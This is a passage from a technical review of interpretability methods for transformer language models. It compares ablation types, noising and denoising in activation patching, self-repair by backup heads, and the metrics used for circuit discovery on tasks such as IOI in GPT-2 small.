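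The X-Proportion result suggests that an algorithm does best when its ablation matches the one the reference circuit is based on. The references for the compiled models included edges that only zero ablation requires, while those for the three language tasks came from studies that used mean activations or activations from other prompts. This would explain why zero ablation did better on the compiled models and worse on the trained ones.

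But this explanation may not be complete. Conmy and colleagues write that they randomised the positional information in the corrupted inputs for both compiled tasks, because components that depend only on position would otherwise go undetected. If they did this in the runs behind the table, the position edge should have shown up, and its absence can't explain the low scores. For the trained models, zeros may also have done badly because they are more disruptive. At one threshold on the docstring task, zeros gave a circuit of 177 edges with a KL divergence of 3.35 from the full model, while corrupted activations gave a circuit of 98 edges with a divergence of 0.67.

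In one experiment on a trained model, zeros appeared to do better. A small two-layer model performed induction, which means continuing a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. There was no reference circuit, so Conmy and colleagues compared circuits by their KL divergence from the full model, and all three algorithms generally reached lower values with zeros. They suggest that zeros may be more disruptive to components that harm performance than to other components. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) similarly suggests that its own zero-ablation scores can be high because the ablation removes heads that interfere with the task.

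The induction result is weak evidence that using zeros leads to better circuits. Conmy and colleagues tested each circuit with the same replacement they had used to find it, so the two sets of scores come from different tests. Zeros also gave lower values in a control network with shuffled weights, which should contain no induction circuit.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson start from the question of how well the model could possibly perform a task without a given component. Let P(x) be the model's normal output distribution on prompt x, and P(x, a) its output when the component has the fixed value a. The average damage from using a is

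g(a) = E[ KL( P(X) ‖ P(X, a) ) ]

where the average is over the prompts X of the task. The optimal constant a* is the value that makes g(a) smallest. There is no formula for it, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

They argue that ablation can harm a model in two ways. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, either by making one input look like another or by contradicting what the remaining components carry. Suppose a model has two equally common inputs with different answers, and relies on one component to tell them apart. If deletion were the only effect, the model should give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead receives its value from the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite.

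Only deletion reflects what the component contributes, so Li and Janson want the ablation with the least spoofing. They consider all methods whose replacement is independent of the current prompt, which they call total ablation. These include zeros, means and random resampling. Any such method uses either a fixed value or values drawn at random, and its expected damage is the average of g(a) over those values. An average can't be lower than the minimum, so

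damage under any total ablation ≥ g(a*)

The optimal constant doesn't depend on the prompt, so it deletes as much information as the other methods. Any extra damage under those methods must therefore come from spoofing. Li and Janson call their method canonical in this sense. The mean is good enough when later layers respond linearly to the component and the loss is squared error, because it is then the optimal constant.

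On the IOI task, they ablated each attention head and MLP of GPT-2 small separately. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 17.7% as much as random resampling, 33.0% as much as means and 88.9% as much as a matched corrupted prompt. Its ranking of the components was also the closest to the ranking from matched prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zeros and about 0.83 for means and random resampling.

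The results for whole circuits were similar. Among 1,000-edge IOI circuits, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 32% lower than the best under matched prompts, 62% lower than the best under mean ablation, and 88% lower than the best under random resampling. The 88% difference is partly due to variation in the IOI templates.

Li and Janson also compared the manual IOI circuit with circuits optimised by an algorithm. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the manual circuit's. Under the other methods, optimised circuits smaller than the manual one had losses 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson take this as support for their method, because a circuit that researchers built from a detailed understanding of the model should score well. This reasoning holds only if the manual circuit is close to correct, which is part of what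 an ablation test is meant to establish.

The proof is sound, but it covers less than the word "canonical" suggests because it doesn't apply to matched corrupted prompts, whose activations still depend on the original sentence. Li and Janson consider that dependence a drawback, since the replacement may contain useful information, but it is the purpose of the method for a researcher who wants to hold the rest of the sentence fixed. Li and Janson also accept that there may be no mathematically correct way to express a component's importance as one number, and that some components have no constant that can replace their activations harmlessly.

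A more serious worry is that training the constants could produce behaviour that the intact model does not use. Li and Janson tested part of this by training constants for random circuits of 400 to 500 edges. These circuits had an average loss of 2.723 on IOI, against 0.176 for an optimised circuit, so constants alone can't make arbitrary parts of the model do the task. But an optimised circuit could still include a dormant mechanism that the constants switch on. Li and Janson think this unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping unused mechanisms. The IOI circuit fits this argument poorly, since eight of its 26 heads are backups.

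A close match on average can also hide failures on rare prompts. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured how often a circuit gives the same wrong answer as the full model. Under optimal ablation, the manual IOI circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on almost every prompt that the model answered correctly, but it reproduced only 10.0% of the model's errors, compared with 15.2% under mean ablation and 40.6% under resampling. In one of their test sets, the model made only 225 errors in 26,000 prompts, so errors can have little influence on the constants that optimal ablation trains to reduce the average loss.

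The higher figure for resampling is not clearly better, because the circuit then also disagreed with the model on about 9% of the prompts that the model got right. Some of the reproduced errors may be accidents of a noisier circuit. For the manual docstring circuit, optimal ablation reproduced more errors than the other methods did (42.5%), so it did not always reproduce the fewest.

The best constants depend on which other components the researcher ablates, so a method like ACDC, which tests thousands of candidate circuits, would have to retrain the constants for each one. Li and Janson therefore had to develop a different search algorithm that learns the circuit and the constants together.

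### Should an IOI circuit include the decision to output a name?

After "John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small could continue with "the" or "his" instead of a name. One part of the model makes a name likely, and another part makes that name "Mary". Miller and colleagues conclude from X-Proportion that the ablation partly determines the task, and they apply this to indirect object identification (IOI). Researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include what makes the model predict a name rather than another word, and mean ablation if they want to take that as given.

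The claim is right about what the two methods remove, but the advice isn't sufficient. Zero ablation can remove the contribution of components that favor names over other words, but the usual metric, the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John", may not detect the change, because a component that raises both logits equally has no direct effect on their difference. The researcher would also need a metric that compares names with other words. Zero ablation also removes every other constant signal, so the resulting circuit would include the components that favor names without showing which ones they are.

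Researchers can specify the question more precisely by choosing the comparison prompts. If the corrupted sentences end where a name would be out of place, the signal for a name is no longer constant, and mean or resample ablation will remove it. *MIB* similarly notes that replacing a name in an IOI prompt with a random one changes the task from producing the indirect object to choosing it over a random name. The comparison prompts therefore account for much of the effect that Miller and colleagues attribute to the ablation method.

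This also means the choice is only partly up to the analyst. Whether to remove a constant signal is a question about the task, and either answer is acceptable. But means, random resampling and optimal constants based on the same prompts are all meant to remove the same varying information. If they give a circuit very different scores, the likely reason is a side effect of the replacement, such as spoofing, and one method can be better than another at avoiding such effects.

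Without a default replacement, a researcher can try several and report the most flattering result, and scores from different studies are hard to compare. *MIB* therefore specifies a corrupted counterpart for every prompt, and it favors activations from these prompts because they are values a component would actually take. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend corrupted prompts, mainly because they let the researcher change one property and control for the rest. Li and Janson prefer optimal constants, which don't require matched prompts and so also suit tasks that have none.

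Matched prompts are the better default for narrow tasks like IOI, where they are easy to write and make clear what the circuit is supposed to explain. Optimal constants are easier to justify for broad behaviours, such as keeping text grammatical. In either case, repeating the ablation with a different replacement is a useful check. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps a set of heads fixed and measures its effect under removal and under patching in two directions, without assuming that one circuit holds for all of these interventions. If a component matters only under zero ablation, it may carry a constant signal, like the position edge in X-Proportion, or the zeros may have disrupted the model. Replacing the activation with its mean over the same prompts can't distinguish these cases because the mean preserves the constant, but using comparison prompts that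 vary the suspected signal can.

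## Choosing the direction: noising or denoising

The direction of patching determines what a result means. If putting a corrupted activation into the clean run (noising) breaks the behaviour, the original activation was necessary to maintain it. If putting a clean activation into the corrupted run (denoising) brings the behaviour back, that activation was sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

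Necessity and sufficiency are both relative to the rest of the run. A head is necessary if replacing its output alone with the corrupted value makes the behaviour fail. It is sufficient if its clean output restores the behaviour in a corrupted run, which still has everything the two prompts share. In the IOI task, a name mover's output could restore "Mary" only because the rest of the corrupted run still handles the grammar and makes a name likely.

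The tracing method of Meng and colleagues is a form of denoising, even though it adds Gaussian noise to the prompt, because it then restores clean activations.

### AND and OR circuits as truth tables

Suppose components A and B both feed C, and only C feeds the output. Let 1 stand for a component's value in the clean run and 0 for its value in the corrupted run. The researcher patches one component at a time.

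| Patched component | C = A AND B, noising | C = A AND B, denoising | C = A OR B, noising | C = A OR B, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 AND 1 = 0, breaks | 1 AND 0 = 0, no effect | 0 OR 1 = 1, no effect | 1 OR 0 = 1, restores |
| B | 1 AND 0 = 0, breaks | 0 AND 1 = 0, no effect | 1 OR 0 = 1, no effect | 0 OR 1 = 1, restores |
| C | C = 0, breaks | C = 1, restores | C = 0, breaks | C = 1, restores |
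| Components found | A, B, C | C | C | A, B, C |

The example comes from Heimersheim and Nanda, who make a slip when describing noising in the OR case. They write that only denoising C restores the output, but they mean that only noising C breaks it.

The same comparison works for effects that vary in degree. Let f(a, b) be the logit difference when A and B have the values a and b.

effect of noising A = f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)

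effect of denoising A = f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)

Noising measures A's contribution while B is clean, and denoising measures it while B is corrupted. The two measurements are equal if A and B contribute additively to the output, and differ only to the extent that A's effect depends on B.

Zhang and Nanda always restored clean activations in the sweeps described earlier, so their comparison of corruptions and metrics covers only denoising. Noising might have given longer lists of heads when several heads have to work together.

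Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, considers evidence that a component is sufficient much stronger than evidence that it merely matters. That is reasonable for a positive result, since an activation that restores the whole answer by itself must carry the relevant information. A negative result under denoising is much weaker evidence. In the AND circuit, it would lead a researcher to discard A and B, even though the circuit doesn't work without them.

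Patching A and B together shows their joint role in either circuit. But GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and the number of larger groups grows exponentially, so researchers can't test every combination.

### Why denoising finds a cross-section

For their "Nobel Peace" example, Heimersheim and Nanda invented a simple circuit. An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer reads both words there and raises the logit of "Prize". Nothing else affects the prediction. The corrupted prompt consists of random English words.

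Noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising the components one at a time finds only the neuron. Restoring the head brings back "Nobel", but the other word is still random, so the neuron lacks one of the two inputs it needs. Restoring the neuron's output is enough by itself because the neuron computed that output in the clean run, using both the head and the embedding. The patch therefore includes the effect of these earlier components but doesn't show that the neuron depends on them.

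A clean activation from layer 9 already includes the effects of the clean activations in layers 0 to 8 that it was computed from. A set of components that restores the behaviour may therefore be only a cross-section of the circuit, with at least one component on every route the information has to take. Suppose two chains, A → B → C and D → E → F, feed the output and the model needs both. Denoising B and E together restores the behaviour, and so does denoising A and F, although the circuit has six components.

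Patching paths gives the same result. In the Nobel example, it is enough to denoise the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron at the same time. A researcher who noises everything else has to leave those two paths clean and also the path from the head to the neuron, because that connection must work too.

The direction of patching matters when researchers test a finished circuit. Miller and colleagues point out that patching clean activations into the circuit's components during a corrupted run can also send the clean signal through edges outside the circuit. Suppose A affects the output through X, and the proposed circuit includes A but omits X. When the researcher denoises A, X receives the clean value and passes it on, so the incomplete circuit appears to work. If the researcher instead runs the clean prompt and noises everything outside the circuit, X has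 its corrupted value and the behaviour fails.

Noising everything outside the circuit is thus the better test for missing steps along a route. It can't reveal a missing alternative route, because a circuit with only one branch of an OR still produces the right answer.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Models contain such alternatives. In the IOI circuit, for example, backup heads compensate when name movers are disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of these heads as OR gates, which explains why noising makes name movers look less important than they are.

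In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a language model with seven billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a particular athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much this changed each later layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer.

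"The Hydra Effect" is named for its finding that after an attention layer is ablated, a later attention layer often increases its contribution. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLPs, so other heads taking over explains only part of the compensation.

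If later layers compensate for 70% of a component's effect, a component that adds 3 logits would appear under noising to add only 0.9. Heimersheim and Nanda expect the remaining 30% to be visible in most cases. It may still fall below a pruning threshold, and ranking components by noising effect could put a strong component that has a backup below a weaker one that has none.

McGrath and colleagues give a similar warning about automated methods, which would rank components by a measure that does not fully reflect how the intact model works. They also raise the harder question of whether a circuit should contain the layer that performs the computation in the intact model or the layers that compensate when that layer is removed. Noising one component at a time mixes the two, because the measured effect is the component's contribution minus any compensation from the rest of the model.

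Denoising does not solve the problem of backup heads. In a true OR, both branches carry the signal in the clean run, but a backup head contributes little in that run and becomes active only when another head fails. Restoring its clean output should therefore do little. Consistent with this, Zhang and Nanda detected no backup heads in their denoising sweeps.

### Self-repair in single heads

The 70% figure describes whole layers in the middle of one model, so it is not a correction factor for attention heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured single heads in several models on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

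self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly contributes 0.5 logits and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the contribution.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount differed widely from head to head. Rushing and Nanda reject any simple rule, such as 70% self-repair for all late heads. The amount also varied between tokens for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction. Averaging over many prompts hides this variation, and a head that looks moderately important may be essential on some prompts and fully replaceable on others.

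Possibly 30% of the self-repair comes from layer normalisation, which divides the final residual stream by a scale proportional to its size. If a head's output points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, ablating it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies the contributions of everything that remains. With S as the scale before ablation and S′ as the scale after it,

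change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head directly contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale makes the measured effect more than a third smaller than the head's direct contribution.

The size of this effect depends on the replacement value. Rushing and Nanda found that, on the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, the scale fell in about 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. This part of self-repair doesn't come from a backup component, so an OR gate doesn't describe it. Researchers can measure it separately by freezing all later components except the scale.

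Nobody has fully explained why models repair themselves. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. But McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. In earlier work on the IOI task, researchers attributed part of the compensation to negative heads, which suppress a name less when other heads promote it less.

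### Which direction ACDC and EAP use

Published accounts disagree about whether the main automated methods use noising or denoising. Miller and colleagues classify ACDC as noising. Méloux and colleagues write in a footnote that ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG commonly measure the restoration of clean activations, which would be denoising. The original papers define all three methods as noising.

ACDC, as Conmy and colleagues define it, puts corrupted values into a clean run. EAP is a faster approximation. For an edge e, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate

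| L(clean prompt, with e set to its corrupted value) − L(clean prompt) |

where L is the metric, and they take the gradient for this estimate from the clean run. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced EAP-IG, which also estimates the effect of corrupting an edge. It averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs.

The confusion may come from the technique EAP is based on. Nanda's original attribution patching is a denoising method, since it estimates the effect of putting a clean activation into the corrupted run, using the gradient from the corrupted run. Syed and colleagues reversed the direction when they applied the idea to edges. The footnote does not undermine the results of Méloux and colleagues, because their importance score also measures the effect of corrupting a component.

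The blended inputs make EAP-IG less purely a noising method than EAP. Suppose C is A + B, capped at 1, which behaves like an OR when A and B are each 0 or 1. In the clean run A and B are both 1, so their sum is 2 and a small decrease in A leaves C unchanged. The gradient is zero, so EAP gives A no importance. In a blend where A and B are each 0.3, their sum is below the cap and the gradient is 1. EAP-IG should therefore give A some importance, though less than it would without the cap.

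### Combining both directions

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the differences between the two directions to sort the edges of a circuit. They run a discovery method both ways and compare the results. When several edges lead into the same component, they classify them as follows:

- AND: edges that only noising finds. The receiving component needs all of them.
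- OR: edges that only denoising finds. Any one of them is enough.
- ADDER: edges that both directions find. Each contributes separately.

They apply this to three methods. For ACDC, they add an edge's effects under noising and denoising and compare the sum with the threshold. For EAP, they add gradient estimates from the clean and corrupted runs. For Edge Pruning, which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep, they train once in each direction and average the results.

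ACDC can recover part of an OR gate even under noising, because it removes edges permanently as it goes. If it tests the edge from A first, noising that edge has no effect, so ACDC removes it. Noising the edge from B then changes the output, so ACDC keeps that edge. If it tests the edge from B first, it keeps the one from A instead. The circuit therefore depends on the search order, and Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results in one experiment. EAP scores each edge with all the others intact, so under noising it misses both edges.

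This also explains why a circuit can pass one test and fail another. The smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate, while the smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour contains every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate. Noising finds a circuit close to the first one, and Chen and colleagues give this as the reason most discovery methods use noising.

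They measure completeness by removing the circuit from GPT-2 small and testing the rest of the model. The table gives the model's accuracy on the IOI task after they removed circuits of 1,000 edges, so lower accuracy means a more complete circuit.

| Method | Noising | Denoising | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| EAP | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

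Most of the improvement comes from denoising, and using both directions lowers accuracy by only another 0.01 to 0.03. None of the improvement comes from adding edges, since all circuits are the same size. Faithfulness is the stronger reason to combine the two directions. Circuits found by denoising alone reproduced the model's behaviour less well than those found by noising, while the combined circuits did about as well as the noising ones, and better with EAP.

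Combined circuits were also more stable. Chen and colleagues repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, using both directions instead of noising alone reduced the average difference by about 22 edges for ACDC, 5 for EAP and 90 for Edge Pruning. This is consistent with part of the instability coming from an arbitrary choice between the branches of OR gates.

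The sorted edges fit what researchers already knew about the IOI circuit. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. An induction head, for example, needed input from both duplicate token and previous token heads. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The three name movers' contributions to the output formed an ADDER gate.

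The combined search takes at most twice as long as the original method, far less time than testing every combination of components. The labels are less reliable than the gains in completeness because they depend on the two circuits having similar sizes. If the noising circuit is much larger, it contains weak ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the comparison mislabels them as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of edges, after finding that the best ratio was between 1.03 and 1.12 to 1.

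The proportions of the gates also depend on the discovery method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of the three types, while Edge Pruning found mostly ADDER edges. An edge's label therefore depends on the search method as well as the model. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which studies how circuits found before further training can mislead researchers afterwards, uses the same three gates.

 *Navigating by Old Maps* also separates them by comparing noising with denoising, so the same cautions apply to its labels.

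Three types of gate don't cover every interaction, and Chen and colleagues note that their method can't identify XOR. In an XOR gate, C is 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1. Noising A changes C from 0 to 1, and so does denoising A. The method therefore finds the edge with both noising and denoising and labels the gate ADDER, even though the effects of A and B don't add. The effects defined earlier would reveal the error, because they are −1 for noising and +1 for denoising, whereas a true ADDER gives the same sign both times. KL divergence is never negative, so it can't show this difference in sign.

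## Choosing the metric

After a patch, GPT-2 small outputs about 50,000 logits. The metric reduces them to a single number, so a patch that changes the logits but not this number appears to have no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a bad choice of metric can be misleading, especially in exploratory patching.

### Definitions

Let r be the correct answer ("Mary"), w a chosen wrong answer ("John"), and z(t) the logit of token t. The model turns logits into probabilities by

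P(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s))

where the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary.

| Metric | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | z(r) − z(w) | Changes that affect both answers equally, and all other words |
| Log probability | log P(r) = z(r) − log Σ exp(z(s)) | Which other words gain or lose |
| Probability | P(r) | The same, and most changes when P(r) is close to 0 or 1 |
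| Accuracy | 1 if r has the highest logit, otherwise 0 | Every change that leaves the top answer the same |
| Rank | Number of tokens with a higher logit than r | Changes in score that leave the order the same |
| KL divergence | Σ P_clean(t) · log(P_clean(t) / P(t)) | Which words changed, and whether the task improved or got worse |

For most of these metrics, the effect of a denoising patch is the value in the patched run minus the value in the corrupted run. KL divergence measures the distance from the clean run, so a successful patch lowers it. Zhang and Nanda therefore subtract the other way round:

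effect = KL(clean ‖ corrupted) − KL(clean ‖ patched)

The logit of the correct answer is a simpler metric than the difference between two logits, but logits have no fixed zero point. Adding 1 to every logit raises the correct answer's logit without changing the model's predictions or the difference between any two logits.

Logit difference works best when there is one right answer and one wrong answer, each a single token. *Beyond Patching* (2026) treats the gap in logit difference between clean and corrupted prompts as the canonical measure for IOI-style circuits, but it has to score multi-token country names by their first token alone. The years task has many right answers. For a prompt with the year 1745, Zhang and Nanda's metric is the sum of the logits of the 54 later years minus the sum for the 45 earlier ones. The zero point of the logits again affects the result, because adding 1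 to every logit raises the metric by 9.

For tasks with several right answers, Hanna and colleagues use the probability difference, which is the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) does the same, and uses logit difference for tasks with a single right answer.

### Equal changes in logits, unequal changes in probability

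If a head adds 2 to the logit of the correct answer and changes nothing else, the effect on the answer's probability depends on what that probability was before.

| Starting probability | New probability | Change in probability | Change in log probability | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | +5.9 points | +1.94 | +2 |
| 27% | 73.2% | +46.2 points | +1.00 | +2 |
| 99% | 99.9% | +0.9 points | +0.01 | +2 |

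With probability as the metric, the same head looks about eight times as important when the answer's probability is 27% as when it is 1%, and almost irrelevant when it is 99%. Log probability works well for unlikely answers but barely changes once the answer is nearly certain.

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logit difference is a more natural unit for a transformer than probability. The residual stream is a sum, and the logit difference corresponds to a direction in it, apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation. A head can easily add 1 to the logit difference whatever the other heads have done, but it can't easily add 20 percentage points to a probability, because that depends on the starting value. They accept that this is only a rough rule, since some components adjust their output to what earlier ones have written.

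Accuracy is even harder to interpret. Suppose three heads each add 1 to the logit difference, which is −2.5 in the corrupted run and +0.5 in the clean run. Restoring any one head leaves "John" as the top answer, so all three appear useless under denoising. Corrupting any one head in the clean run makes "John" the top answer, so all three appear essential under noising. An AND gate would produce the same results, but these heads' effects are additive. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous metrics for exploratory patching and consider accuracy better suited to confirmatory tests of whether the circuit gets the answer right.

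The choice of metric can considerably change which heads are detected. Zhang and Nanda patched a small four-layer model on 200 docstring prompts, which require the model to supply the name of a function's next parameter. They tested each head at each token position, using token replacement. Logit difference detected seven combinations of head and position, KL divergence three and probability two. All three metrics detected heads 3.0 and 3.6 at the last token, which earlier manual work had identified as the heads that move the parameter name to the output. Logit difference's longer list was not clearly better, because only three of its seven detections belong to the manually identified circuit, while both of probability's do.

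In factual recall, the metric also affects which token positions look important.

### How probability hides negative heads

In Zhang and Nanda's first IOI experiment, probability was the only metric that missed negative head 11.10 under token replacement. The corrupted prompt had already lowered the probability of the original answer to 0.03, so no patch could reduce it by more than 0.03.

The average effect over all heads was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015. To count as detected, a harmful head therefore had to score below

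0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027

Head 11.10 removed roughly three quarters of the remaining probability, but its score of −0.022 still fell inside the band. The other negative head, 10.7, fell outside it only because it removed at least nine tenths of the remaining probability. Gaussian corruption left the answer with a probability of 0.13, so negative heads had more probability to remove, and the probability metric detected both.

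When Zhang and Nanda used a stronger corruption, replacing all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. No head could lower it by a measurable amount, so the probability metric missed both negative heads. Logit difference has no such floor and still detected both.

The floor at zero is a problem for denoising in particular. In the clean run, the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.48, and corrupting a negative head should raise it, so noising can still reveal the effect. Probability difference is also less affected by the floor because it can be negative. On the years task, Hanna and colleagues measured a difference of −0.46 for corrupted prompts, well above the minimum of −1.

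KL divergence isn't a reliable way to find negative heads either. In Zhang and Nanda's second IOI experiment, logit difference found both negative heads, but KL divergence missed them under either corruption. KL divergence keeps rising as the probability of "Mary" approaches zero, so a limit on its range can't explain the misses. On the years task with token replacement, however, only KL divergence marked head 10.7 as harmful.

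Dividing by the low baseline creates a different problem. Stolfo and colleagues (2023) studied arithmetic with a metric that averages the relative gain in the right answer's probability and the relative loss in the wrong one's. If a patch raises the right answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.011, the metric counts that one-percentage-point gain as tenfold. When Zhang and Nanda applied this metric to GPT-J with token replacement, they found an extremely sharp peak across the MLP layers, which they attributed mainly to the tiny probability in the denominator.

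### When damage looks like recovery

Logit difference can rise because the right answer's logit goes up or because the wrong answer's logit goes down. After token replacement, the model is usually confident in the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model can look like a partial recovery. The numbers below are illustrative and assume a clean logit difference of 3.

| Run | P("Mary") | P("John") | Logit difference | Normalised effect |
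|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0.03 | 0.60 | −3 | 0 |
| Patch A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Patch B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose one patch makes "Mary" ten times as likely, while another leaves the probability of "Mary" unchanged and spreads the probability of "John" over unrelated words. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" can give both patches the same score, because it depends only on the ratio of the two names' probabilities.

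Heimersheim and Nanda check the logit or log probability of each answer separately. Patch A raises the log probability of "Mary" by 2.3, and patch B leaves it unchanged. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) includes this check as standard, reporting the logit difference and the log probabilities of the clean and corrupted answers for each patch on 160 pairs of prompts.

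A patch can also raise the log probability of the right answer without changing its logit. If a patch lowers the logit of "John" until it equals that of "Mary" and changes no other logit, the probability of "Mary" rises from 0.03 to about 0.07, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The raw logits show that only "John" changed. The patch has not necessarily damaged the model, since the IOI circuit works partly by stopping the name movers from copying "John". But the patched component suppresses the wrong answer and may do nothing to promote the right one, which is probably a different mechanism.

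The risk of this false positive also depends on the corrupted prompt. In Hanna and colleagues' version of the IOI task, a third name replaces the second "John", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely. The logit difference is 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones, so a patch that pushes the two logits together gains nothing. In another of their tasks, the model names the country that belongs to a capital, and the corrupted prompt contains a different capital. The values there are 6.12 and −6.72. A patch that made the two countries equally likely by damaging the model would score

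(0 − (−6.72)) / (6.12 − (−6.72)) = 0.52

or about half of a full recovery.

### What KL divergence adds

Negative heads cause a further problem when researchers test a whole circuit. Suppose a model's positive heads add 7 to the logit difference and its negative heads subtract 3.5, for a total of 3.5. A circuit with half of the positive contribution and no negative heads also reaches 3.5, so it appears perfectly faithful. If it includes more of the positive heads, it has a larger logit difference than the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

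When Conmy and colleagues used ACDC to maximise the logit difference on the IOI task, some of the resulting circuits had logit differences above 15, while the full model's was about 4. Such a circuit performs the task far more strongly than the model does, so it describes the model poorly.

A researcher could instead set ACDC to match the model's logit difference, but Conmy and colleagues found this unstable. Suppose the target is 3.5 and removing a certain edge lowers the circuit's logit difference by 1. If the circuit's logit difference is currently 5, the removal brings it closer to the target, so ACDC discards the edge. If it is 3, the same removal takes it further away, and ACDC may keep the edge. Whether ACDC keeps an edge therefore depends on which edges it has already removed. During one run of an early version, the logit difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0.

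KL divergence is zero only when the two output distributions are identical. It penalises a circuit for being too confident or not confident enough, so leaving out the negative heads no longer improves the score without limit. It also needs no list of right and wrong answers, so researchers can use it for any next-token prediction task. Conmy and colleagues call it the "least flawed" metric they tried.

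KL divergence doesn't fully solve the problem of negative heads, because the effects of omitted heads can still cancel out. In the example above, the circuit with half of the positive contribution gives "Mary" and "John" the same relative probabilities as the full model, so KL divergence would detect the missing heads only through their effect on other words. One advantage of KL divergence over an average logit difference is that researchers compute it for each prompt before averaging, so a circuit that is too strong on some prompts and too weak on others still gets a bad score.

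### What KL divergence costs

KL divergence also registers changes that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose the clean model gives "Mary" 0.48, "John" 0.02, "the" 0.30 and "his" 0.20. A patch leaves both names alone but changes "the" to 0.10 and "his" to 0.40. The logit difference is the same as before, while the KL divergence is

0.30 × log(0.30 / 0.10) + 0.20 × log(0.20 / 0.40) = 0.19

In the main IOI example of Conmy and colleagues, ACDC kept any edge whose removal raised the divergence by at least 0.0575. It would have kept this edge, even though the edge only helps to choose between "the" and "his".

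KL divergence has no upper limit, which makes its values hard to compare between tasks. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) therefore measures faithfulness with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two distributions with their average. After normalisation, it lies between 0 and 1.

KL divergence can also cause numerical problems. In theory every token has a probability above zero, but Wu and colleagues found that very small probabilities often round to zero in practice, for example with Pythia-160M. If the clean model gives such a token any probability, the KL divergence is infinite. Higher numerical precision did not prevent this. Wu and colleagues report only logit and probability differences in their main results, although their experiments with KL divergence led to the same conclusions. The infinite values come from how the divergence is computed, not from the metric itself.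 Calculating log probabilities directly from the logits avoids taking the logarithm of a rounded zero.

KL effects can also become erratic when the model is almost certain of its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found this while studying whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers, and found that a gradient-based measure changed more smoothly in the same situation. The study did not test circuits, but capable models are also nearly certain of their answers on many circuit tasks.

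### What happened when researchers switched metric

Conmy and colleagues ran three discovery algorithms once with KL divergence and once with a task-specific metric. That metric was logit difference for the IOI and docstring tasks and probability difference for the years task. The scores again measure how well each algorithm recovered the manual circuit's edges (1 is perfect, about 0.5 is chance). Each cell lists the score with KL divergence first and the score with the task-specific metric second.

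| Task | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869, 0.589 | 0.823, 0.707 | 0.789, 0.836 |
| Years | 0.853, 0.461 | 0.806, 0.812 | 0.693, 0.706 |
| Docstring | 0.982, 0.972 | 0.937, 0.942 | 0.805, 0.821 |

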